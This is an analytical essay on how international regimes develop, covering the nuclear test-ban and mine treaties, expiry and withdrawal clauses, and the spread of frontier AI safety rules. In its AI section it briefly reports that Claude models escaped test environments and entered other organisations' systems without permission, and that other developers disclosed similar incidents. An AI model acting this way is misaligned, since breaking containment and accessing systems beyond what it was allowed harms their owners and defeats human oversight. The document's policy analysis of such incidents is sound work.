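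Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000, but President Putin signed a law revoking the ratification in November 2023. Russia said it was matching the position of the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The revocation had little legal effect, since eight other states were already keeping the treaty out of force. Russia also remained a signatory and kept its monitoring stations running. But the decision removed one obstacle to a future Russian test and made the other eight states less likely to ratify.

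Better monitoring has not changed this. Doubts about detecting small tests were prominent in the 1999 Senate debate. The monitoring network was far more capable by the Academy's 2012 review, but the Senate has never voted on the treaty again. Some opponents want the United States to keep the option of testing even if it can detect cheating by others.

The lack of a treaty in force matters most when the network's data are unclear. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret test in June 2020, which China denied. The network had recorded two very small seismic events, too weak for their cause to be identified. If the treaty were in force, its members could request an on-site inspection, which would need the support of 30 of the 51 members of its governing council. The organisation preparing for the treaty has practised such inspections in two large field exercises,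 but has no legal right to carry out a real one.

Governments had nonetheless largely stopped testing. From 1999 to the end of 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear weapon. The treaty may be part of the reason, but the main nuclear powers had mostly stopped before it opened for signature, and their computer models and past test data reduce the military need for new explosions. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, but it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions.

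### Mines and a hostile neighbour

Governments negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty much faster. In May 1996, consensus talks under an older weapons convention produced only limited restrictions on anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a full ban. They adopted the text in September 1997, and 122 states signed it that December.

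Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear mined land, and can request extensions for clearance. They cannot use reservations to exempt themselves from parts of the treaty. During the negotiations, the United States proposed changes including an exception for Korea and a delay, but withdrew its proposals when the other negotiators would not agree.

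No international trial preceded the ban, although some countries had already stopped using or exporting mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross had also published a study of 26 conflicts in 1996, which concluded that the mines' military value was too limited to justify the harm they did to civilians. Campaigners shamed governments that hesitated, but those that stayed out faced no trade restrictions. China, India, Russia and the United States never joined.

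The treaty has no inspectors of its own. Members report on themselves, and campaign groups publish the *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly review of every country's record. They launched it at the members' first meeting, in Mozambique in May 1999, as UNIDIR noted that year. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Recorded casualties worldwide fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, but rose to more than 6,000 in 2024. These figures include casualties from other explosives left behind by war. Recent conflicts in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine account for much of the increase.

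Nobody left the treaty in its first 26 years. Then five European countries on or near Russia's border withdrew in quick succession.

| Country | Ratified or acceded | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
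| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five governments said, in essence, that they wanted the option of using mines to slow an attack on their own territory, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and was using mines there on a huge scale. Critics answered that modern armies have other ways to defend a border and that mines would endanger civilians for decades. None of the five claimed that the ban had been badly written or had come too quickly.

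Geography explains the five withdrawals better than weaker commitment among later adopters does, although all five states joined at least four years after the treaty entered into force. Finland and Poland had hesitated to join partly because of their eastern borders, and they left over the same concern when the threat grew.

The withdrawal clause may have made them leave sooner. Withdrawal normally takes effect six months after notice, but if the country is at war when the six months end, it has to wait until the war is over. This prevents a member from abandoning the ban when it most wants mines, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave while still at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not use the normal exit, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The text does not provide for suspension, and other members objected.

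The five countries that left are still bound by the weaker rules of May 1996, which restrict where and how they may lay mines. Russia, China and the United States have accepted those rules too. This older regime developed in steps and includes the main military powers, but it still allows mines. Russia's conduct in Ukraine suggests that the rules have not restrained Russia much.

### Why speed explains so little

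| | Main negotiations | Shared technical trials beforehand | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 1968 to 1992 | Inspections and data exchange | 1997 |
| TRIPS | 1986 to 1994 | None | 1995 |
| Test-ban treaty | 1994 to 1996 | Monitoring network | Not in force |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1996 to 1997 | None | 1999 |

The mine treaty was made quickly and has operated for more than a quarter of a century, while the test-ban treaty, whose monitoring took twenty years to prepare, has never entered into force. This suggests that haste is not the main danger.

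Of the four regimes, only the Chemical Weapons Convention plausibly succeeded partly because of earlier trials. The trials helped governments accept inspections at sensitive sites, and without inspections governments would have been much less confident that others were destroying their weapons. But the Soviet Union changed its position on verification in 1987, before the trial inspections began, so the trials cannot explain the most important political concession. Trials of the test-ban network were longer and more realistic. They mostly settled whether monitoring would work, but they did not persuade the remaining governments to ratify.

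TRIPS survived through delays and exceptions, as governments discovered after signing that the rules did not suit every member. Members of the ozone regime used revision mainly to tighten modest first limits, whereas TRIPS began with demanding rules, and each relaxation needed the agreement of countries that benefited from them. A smaller agreement on counterfeit goods would have spared poor countries some of this difficulty, but the drug companies' home governments had little reason to offer it because it would have given the companies much less of what they wanted.

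The mine and test-ban treaties both faced the problem that states hesitate to disarm before their rivals do. The test-ban treaty's negotiators tried to solve this by requiring 44 states to ratify it before it took effect, which let any one of them block it. The founders of the mine treaty went ahead without Russia, and Russia's neighbours eventually left. A gradual start would not have removed either difficulty, because small groups of willing states face them too. Going ahead without Russia still led to some disarmament. Finland had destroyed about a million mines before it withdrew, and would have to make or buy new ones to use mines again.

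## Does room for revision make agreements last?

Governments revised both the ozone rules and the patent rules after adopting them, and both are still in force. Negotiators can plan for such changes by giving an agreement an expiry date, an amendment procedure or a right to leave. These provisions can make an agreement easier to repair, but also easier to abandon.

### Learning who gains

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, modelled why states limit the length of an agreement. In the model, two states expect to gain from cooperation but do not know how the gains will divide between them, and they can find out only by cooperating. They can sign a permanent agreement straight away, or sign a short one, see how it works and renegotiate.

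Suppose two countries agree to accept each other's safety tests for medical devices. The agreement is worth 100 in total over each five-year term. The country whose manufacturers do better will gain 80 and the other 20, but neither knows in advance which it will be. Under a permanent agreement, that division continues. If the agreement expires after five years, the countries can adjust its terms so that each gains 50 in the next term.

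The model assumes that states dislike risk. Suppose each country values a gain of $x$ at $\sqrt{x}$, so that losing 30 hurts more than winning 30 pleases. The first term is the same under either plan. For the second, a permanent agreement has an expected value to each country of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{80} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{20} \approx 6.71$$

which equals the value of a certain gain of 45. Renegotiation offers a certain 50, so each country prefers the short agreement if the new talks cost it less than 5.

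The calculation changes if the countries cannot tell what the agreement did. An epidemic, for example, might distort sales of medical devices so much that the countries could not work out the agreement's effect from five years of figures. Koremenos calls such outside influences noise. The last column below shows the result if noise hides the agreement's effect half the time, and the countries then keep the old division but still pay for the talks.

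| Possible division of gains | Most each would pay to renegotiate if experience is clear | Most each would pay if experience is clear half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 80 and 20 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 90 and 10 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Short terms are therefore most useful when states are very unsure who will gain, can learn from experience and can renegotiate easily. If states are very unsure who will gain but can neither learn from experience nor renegotiate easily, a permanent agreement may still be better.

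By the end of the first term, the favoured country knows that it is winning and would rather keep its 80. It accepts 50 because the old agreement has expired and because *Loosening the Ties that Bind* assumes that renegotiation reflects new information but no change in bargaining power. Real agreements can change bargaining power as well as information. If five years of extra sales have made the favoured country's industry dominant, the country may demand 80 again.

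Learning can also end an agreement. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models states that can leave at any time and learn whom the rules favour only as disputes arise. A state leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the rules work against it. Vague rules can prolong such an agreement because members learn more slowly, while clear precedents can shorten it. Whether experience strengthens an agreement therefore depends heavily on whether a disappointed state can get better terms before it leaves.

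### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years

Koremenos's main case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 would have made it permanent, but Italy, West Germany and others objected to giving up nuclear weapons forever. They did not know which countries would join, how the treaty would affect their security, or whether it would hold back their nuclear industries. Some Europeans also feared it would obstruct European integration.

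The final text postponed the decision. Twenty-five years after the treaty took effect in 1970, its members would hold a conference to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Until then, they could review its operation every five years. By 1995 the fear about European integration had proved groundless, and the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

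A limited term followed by a permanent one matches the sequence in the model, and the treaty might have had fewer members without it. But by 1995 the Cold War was over, and the United States campaigned hard for a permanent extension. The members also left the treaty's text unchanged. Governments unhappy with the nuclear powers instead got political promises, including stronger reviews and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

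The timing of the decision also mattered. In 1990, before the discoveries in Iraq, the evidence made inspections look much more effective than it did in 1995, when the decision was made.

After the indefinite extension, states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. The 2015 and 2022 review conferences both ended without an agreed final document, but the treaty continued. An expiry date would have given these states more influence, but the treaty might have lapsed.

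### What a random sample can test

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested the same reasoning on a random sample of treaties. She predicted that states would use limited terms more often when uncertainty was high. Her later dataset covers 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. One set of coders judged the problem each agreement faced and a separate set recorded its provisions, so nobody could adjust one judgement to fit the other. The coders found high uncertainty in 60 percent of the agreements, and limited terms were more common in these, as she had predicted. Koremenos reports limited terms in just over half of the environmental agreements, well below the share among economic ones.

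This is good evidence about how governments design agreements. It does not show that agreements with limited terms keep states cooperating for longer, because the test did not cover what happened after governments chose the term.

### What governments learn from investment disputes

Investment treaties provide far more examples of what happens afterwards. Most let a foreign investor take the host government to arbitration. Their wording is often so broad that governments discover what they have promised only when an investor brings a claim.

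Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, listed 177 renegotiated treaties between pairs of countries. About 60 percent of the renegotiations produced a new treaty, and the rest amended the old one. They followed 2,043 treaties year by year and estimated the chance that a treaty still in its original form would change. The main factor they tested was the number of new claims against either government in the previous year or years. They also accounted for influences such as the treaty's age, entry into the European Union and a change in the governing party's ideology.

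Recent claims against the governments made renegotiation clearly more likely. The model predicts that about 15 percent of treaties would be renegotiated within thirty years if neither government had faced a recent claim, and about 25 percent if there had been three or more claims in the previous three years. But a rise in claims worldwide did not make renegotiation more likely, and neither did renegotiation by neighbouring countries.

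Governments had often signed these treaties because their competitors did, yet they seem to have reconsidered them mainly after investors brought claims against their own country. A published record of other countries' difficulties was apparently not enough to make them reconsider, which casts doubt on the idea that later adopters benefit from the first adopters' experience.

Besides teaching a government about its treaties, an investor's claim may cost it a lot of money and anger voters. South Africa reviewed its treaties after European investors challenged its black economic empowerment rules for mining. The government had learned how far the treaties reached, but it also had a new reason to dislike them, and the data cannot separate these two effects.

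The result was stronger when Haftel and Thompson counted terminated treaties along with renegotiated ones. Experience therefore predicts change, including termination. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (Thompson, Broude and Haftel, 2019) reports that about 300 of more than 3,000 investment agreements had been renegotiated or terminated.

Revision often strengthens an agreement. China gave investors better access to arbitration in its later treaties, as Chinese companies invested more abroad. Castle (2019) found in *The Political Economy of Preferential Market Integration* that countries revise their trade agreements surprisingly often and that most amendments deepen the commitments.

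### The case against easy revision and exit

In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer compares a right to leave to an insurance policy. The right encourages more states to join, and may let them accept more demanding duties, because they can get out if the agreement turns out badly. But it also lets a government leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Other members may expect this and spend less on carrying out the agreement.

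In the medical device example, suppose one country needs a new laboratory that costs 20 and brings in 5 a year, so it takes four years to pay for itself. If the other country can leave the agreement on six months' notice, the first may decide not to build the laboratory, and the agreement will work badly even if neither country leaves.

Negotiators can reduce this danger without making the agreement permanent. They can forbid withdrawal for the first few years, or require long notice. Many investment treaties keep protecting existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. If negotiators make leaving too hard, though, some governments will refuse to join and others may break the rules.

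Powerful states can also reopen a bargain by threatening to leave. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, the body that governs international mail. It obtained lower costs, particularly relative to China, and stayed. The same threat from a small country would probably have achieved much less. Repeated negotiation can favour experienced negotiators as well. Castle finds that governments first secure the terms they want from less important partners, then use those terms as precedents in larger deals.

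A long term seems to avoid these problems, and the legal scholar Julian Nyarko treated an agreement's durability as a sign of commitment. He compared American treaties, which need the Senate's approval, with executive agreements, which do not follow that procedure. The treaties stayed longer on the government's list of agreements in force, and he concluded that they were more serious promises.

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) replied that he had ignored how long governments meant each agreement to last. Among the 76 American agreements in her sample, executive agreements faced high uncertainty far more often than treaties and were far more likely to have a planned end. A permanent treaty may also require little. She contrasts the permanent convention against racial discrimination, which she thinks demanded little change from the United States, with the temporary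 coffee agreements that began in 1962.

The coffee agreements limited exports to keep prices up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to preserve their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term made a deal possible, and members changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 one. Several of the agreements would look short-lived if counted separately, but cooperation continued for more than 25 years.

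Koremenos is right that a planned ending need not be a failure. Her claim that the coffee cartel ended because its problems were solved is less convincing. Prices roughly halved after members suspended the export limits in 1989, and growers are unlikely to have seen that as a solution.

### How often do states leave?

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. About half of the states that left later returned. By some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to leave. Withdrawal was more likely when a state's preferences had moved away from those of other members or its power was declining. It was no more likely in organisations with strong enforcement.

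The two researchers extended their figures to 2026 for Good Authority, a political science website, and still found no upward trend. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, but only six met the researchers' definition of a formal organisation. Leaving six would still be a sharp break with the past, because the United States had left only 18 such organisations in its history and never more than two in a year.

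Their definition requires a founding treaty, at least three members and an independent secretariat, so it excludes withdrawals from the Paris Agreement and presumably from the Mine Ban Treaty. States also rarely leave treaties. From 1945 to 2010, they deposited 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties with the United Nations and withdrew unilaterally 572 times.

Withdrawals seldom destroy an international organisation. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014 and found that, on average, withdrawals did not raise the risk of death, although the departure of a founding member did. Organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left. The researchers suggest that such an exit may prompt reforms or unite the remaining members, and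 that the state may come back.

### How often do organisations die?

Of 561 international organisations created since 1815, 218 (39 percent) no longer exist, according to a count by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cited in Debre and Dijkstra's *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2020). Those that died had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them died within twenty years of founding. Many died around the world wars and the end of the Cold War. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading cause.

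Some of these deaths were closer to reorganisations. Successors replaced 61 of the 218 organisations, and another 40 or so merged with or joined other bodies. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired, although planned expiry may be common among agreements.

Other organisations still exist but do very little. Julia Gray found that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning, and that the rest were either dead or "zombies" of this kind. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed them in 2012. Counting only the organisations that have died would therefore overstate how well many regimes have lasted.

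Debre and Dijkstra tested whether flexibility helps organisations survive. They read the founding treaties of 150 organisations, including a few prominent ones they deliberately added to the sample. They recorded whether members could withdraw, amend the treaty or decide by majority, and whether the organisation's mandate was loosely worded. By 2014, 36 of the organisations had ceased to exist, 16 had been replaced and nine had joined other bodies. None of the flexibility measures had a detectable effect on survival.

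Staff size was the only significant predictor of death. Organisations with more than 50 employees were less likely to die, perhaps because staff can find compromises or new tasks when an organisation is in trouble. But exact staff numbers were missing mostly for organisations that had died, and the researchers classed those without numbers as small if descriptions gave no sign of a large staff. Poor records of dead organisations could therefore explain some of the apparent protection from a large staff.

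Debre and Dijkstra's finding on flexibility is a reason not to assume that an amendment clause will save a regime. It is a weaker test of staged development, because a clause in a founding treaty does not show whether members used it. They also count GATT as a failure because the WTO replaced it. In a study of how regimes develop, that replacement would count as a new stage of the trade regime.

### Why a simple comparison would mislead

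None of these datasets records whether a regime's main rules were complete at the start or grew in steps, though Debre and Dijkstra's measures come closest. Even if researchers added that information, a simple comparison could make regimes that grew in steps look more durable when growing in steps had no effect.

Suppose governments create 160 regimes, and each has an even chance of surviving any ten-year period. After ten years, 80 remain. Members of 40 of these then add a second set of rules, which makes no difference to survival. A researcher who looks back after twenty years would find this:

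| | Classed as staged | Classed as one-step |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes at the start | 40 | 120 |
| Died before year 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Died between years 10 and 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Alive at year 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share surviving | 50% | 17% |

Staged regimes seem three times as likely to survive only because a regime has to reach its tenth year to count as staged. Among regimes alive at year ten, half of each group survives to year twenty. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that organisations with more members are less likely to die may have a similar weakness. It uses the last recorded membership, and organisations that live longer have more time to recruit. Downs and colleagues' study of surviving environmental agreements has a similar problem.

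The difficulty of the problem can also create a false link between gradual design and survival. Suppose 80 percent of regimes survive when the problem is easy and 30 percent when it is hard, whatever their design. If 40 of 50 gradual regimes deal with easy problems, 35 of the 50 (70 percent) will survive. If only 10 of 50 complete regimes deal with easy problems, 20 of the 50 (40 percent) will survive. The difference in survival would come entirely from the difficulty of the problems.

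The bias could instead make flexibility look less helpful than it is. If governments choose flexible terms when they are most uncertain, as Koremenos finds, flexible agreements face more risk from the start. They might survive no longer than rigid ones even if flexibility helped them a great deal. This could explain why Debre and Dijkstra found no effect.

Age complicates the comparison further. Older regimes have had more time to accumulate amendments and protocols, and young organisations are more likely to cease to exist. Comprehensive regimes also cluster in the years after the Second World War and the Cold War, so an apparent effect of design could easily be an effect of the period in which the regimes were created.

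A fair study would include every serious attempt to regulate a technology in a given period, including negotiations that failed and agreements that stopped after their first step. Researchers would classify each attempt by what governments planned and first agreed, without knowing how it turned out. They would compare regimes with similar problems, members and outside pressure, and follow them for the same number of years. They would count a successor such as the WTO as a continuation if it kept the earlier regime's main purpose. They would measure members' conduct as well as the regime's survival. To study the effect of adding a second stage, they would start that comparison on the date members added it.

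Such a study would need many cases. If 70 percent of gradual regimes and 50 percent of complete ones survived, researchers would need about 90 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Probably fewer than 180 technology regimes are similar enough to compare. Researchers could learn more by following individual rules within a few regimes, such as the ozone treaty's rules for different chemicals, because the members and procedures stay largely the same.

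## Which AI rules have spread from early adopters?

Governments have regulated advanced AI for only a few years, but one rule has already gone through enough versions to trace. It applies to companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In its fullest form, it requires them to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the authorities. A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for, how much risk the developer would accept and how it would keep the risk below that level.

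Companies published AI safety frameworks before any government required them to. Several developers began doing so in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

### From company promises to law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments did not require companies to report incidents and set no penalties. Companies could change their approach as the science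 developed if they explained the change publicly.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, ten of them from the original 16. The other six (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) were not on its list, ten months after the deadline. By this count, more than a third of the first signatories had not published a framework, which was the part of their promise that was easiest to check. However, METR may have left out documents that it did not regard as frontier safety policies.

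The European Union made a version of the rule binding. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and has placed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for the most advanced models. Companies can meet these duties by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The relevant part is in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs the code gives its framework and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The company publishes summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It also reports serious incidents to the office, within two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten for a death. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI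 among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill on frontier models, S.B. 1047. A year later he signed a milder one, S.B. 53. It covers developers that have used at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but takes effect on 1 January 2027.

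On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of safeguards in the two-page text: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

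| | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | California, 2025 | New York, 2025 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Sent to the regulator, with a public summary where needed | Public | Public, in more detail than in California | No duty to publish one |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | 2 to 15 days to report | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | No duty to report |
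| Outside evaluation | Company explains any outside role | Expected for new frontier models, with exceptions | Company discloses whether it used any | Company discloses whether it used any | Promised |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary way to meet a binding law | Binding | Binding from 2027 | Voluntary |

### What later versions kept and dropped

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. All nine call for developers to write and update their own framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. They differ more in which models and harms they cover. American bills define a catastrophe as at least 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The European rules also cover dangers such as large-scale manipulation.

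CSIS observes that the strictest American proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. These laws therefore mostly require leading companies to do what they had already promised, but they make it harder for a company to abandon its promises when a competitor pulls ahead.

As a side effect, California's approach also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Suppose one developer's framework promises 30 days of outside testing before every release, and another's promises "appropriate" testing. If both test for a week, the state can fine the first but would struggle to fine the second. New York's demand for more detail may help, but nobody will know until companies have applied both laws for some time.

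The White House Accord does not require companies to publish a framework. This makes little immediate difference, because all six signatories were already on METR's list and California's law still applies to developers above its thresholds. A bigger change is that the Accord's signatories are all American, whereas the Seoul signatories included companies from China, South Korea, Europe and the Middle East.

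The Accord's four layers resemble a passage in the EU code that divides responsibility for risk among managers, internal monitors, auditors and a board committee. The White House may have borrowed from the code, but both documents could also have drawn on ordinary corporate practice, since banks have long arranged their risk controls in much the same way.

### Did experience prompt the changes?

Incident reporting is the largest addition since Seoul, but the Seoul commitments did not prompt it. The European Parliament approved the AI Act, which included a duty to report serious incidents, in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit. The Seoul commitments and the later code developed partly in parallel, although a simple timeline would make the code look like a revision of the commitments.

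Several changes in the American bills came from political opposition. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics called a "kill switch". According to CSIS, this was one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it. New York's bill originally required outside evaluations, but legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar one to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Nobody had yet tried either requirement under these laws, so there were no results to learn from.

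Outside evaluation returned in 2026, when Illinois approved a bill requiring it, S.B. 315, and the Accord's signatories promised it voluntarily. By then the risks had become more visible. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House considered reviewing such models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access.

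Anthropic also reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. The Accord included a promise that models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine notes that this wording followed the disclosures. This sequence is the best evidence that experience changed the rule, although it rests mainly on timing. As with nuclear inspections after Iraq, alarming discoveries seem to have influenced the rules more than any planned trial did.

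The Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. But the text also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If that happened, the Accord would develop in stages, as chemical exporters' voluntary rules did.

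Other governments will find it hard to learn whether these rules work, even when they can read the text, because so much of the evidence is confidential. California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, although the state is due to publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. European companies' full reports go to the AI Office. Even the rules of the American early-access scheme were secret in September 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them. There are good reasons to keep some details from hackers and competitors.

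### The EU AI Act as a nearly complete regime

The AI Act as a whole developed very differently from the rule on frameworks. It fits the definition of a complete regime fairly well, because the original 2024 text contained bans, duties, regulators and fines. Its provisions were set to apply in stages, and in July 2026 the European Union changed several of the dates.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
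|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties by the Commission | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Not in the 2024 text | 2 December 2026 |
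| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to its preamble, the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules mainly because standards bodies were late with the technical standards companies would use to comply, and member states were late in setting up national authorities. Keeping the old dates would have raised costs considerably. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, and legislators separated the AI changes from a larger package to finish them in time. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

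This delay shows that governments can finish a legal text long before the standards and staff it depends on are ready. It gives critics of comprehensive regulation no evidence that the high-risk rules were too strict or did not work, because those rules had never applied. A more gradual law might have avoided setting dates that the authorities could not meet, but it would eventually have needed the same standards. Because the dates were staggered, the Union could postpone one part and leave the rest in force. The law firm Steptoe (2026) stresses that the duties for general-purpose models continued as before.

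Other amendments did respond to experience. The Act had required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies reported that this was a heavy burden, particularly for small firms, and the Union reduced it to a duty to support staff training. Businesses have an interest in describing rules as burdensome, so their reports are weaker evidence than an independent evaluation. The Union added the new bans in response to the spread of "nudification" apps, which produce fake naked images of real people.

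The code of practice may need revision sooner. Its drafters assumed that the strictest duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model falls under these duties if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that mark within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, review the chapter roughly every two years and allow emergency changes in rare cases. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" also has a gap, because it suits finished AI products better than the models inside them. The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the guidelines are not binding.

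### Borrowing before the results are in

Some countries have passed laws that resemble parts of the AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" uses such as medical care and lending. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, also sorts systems by risk. Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill in December 2024.

Other countries have taken a lighter approach. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI development and imposes no fines. Canada's bill on high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The Trump administration opposes European-style regulation and many of the AI laws that American states have passed.

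South Korea and Vietnam began to apply their AI laws well over a year before the main European high-risk duties are due to start. They may therefore have learned from the European debate, but they could not have learned from the results of those duties. If the AI Act influenced them, it was probably through imitation, shared expert advice or the wish to keep access to the European market, which also helped to spread data protection laws. Although both countries adopted their laws after the EU, they may produce the first evidence of how such rules work.

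### A treaty without enough ratifications

The Council of Europe, which wrote Convention 108 on data protection, has also produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council's 46 member states drafted it over two years with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

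*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi, finds that the Commission and the United States dominated the talks. GPPi expects two of the compromises, exemptions for national security and for the regulation of private companies, to weaken the treaty. But it also argues that compromise made the treaty more robust, by opening it to more countries and making it easier to adapt. Treaties often trade stronger rules for wider membership, but China, one of the two leading AI powers, took no part in this one.

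Each party to the treaty has to address the risks from private companies but can decide how. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles directly to these companies. The European Union will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures".

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member. Fifteen of the signatories are members, so ratification by any three of them and one more state could bring the treaty into force.

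*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, draws on work by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh to explain the slow progress. According to the article, governments improve their reputation as soon as they sign, whereas ratification requires work at home. Entry into force would also start regular meetings at which the parties interpret the treaty and monitor its application. This explanation seems plausible, but two years is not unusually long. Convention 108 took four years to enter into force and later had considerable influence.

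### Summits, reports and shared tests

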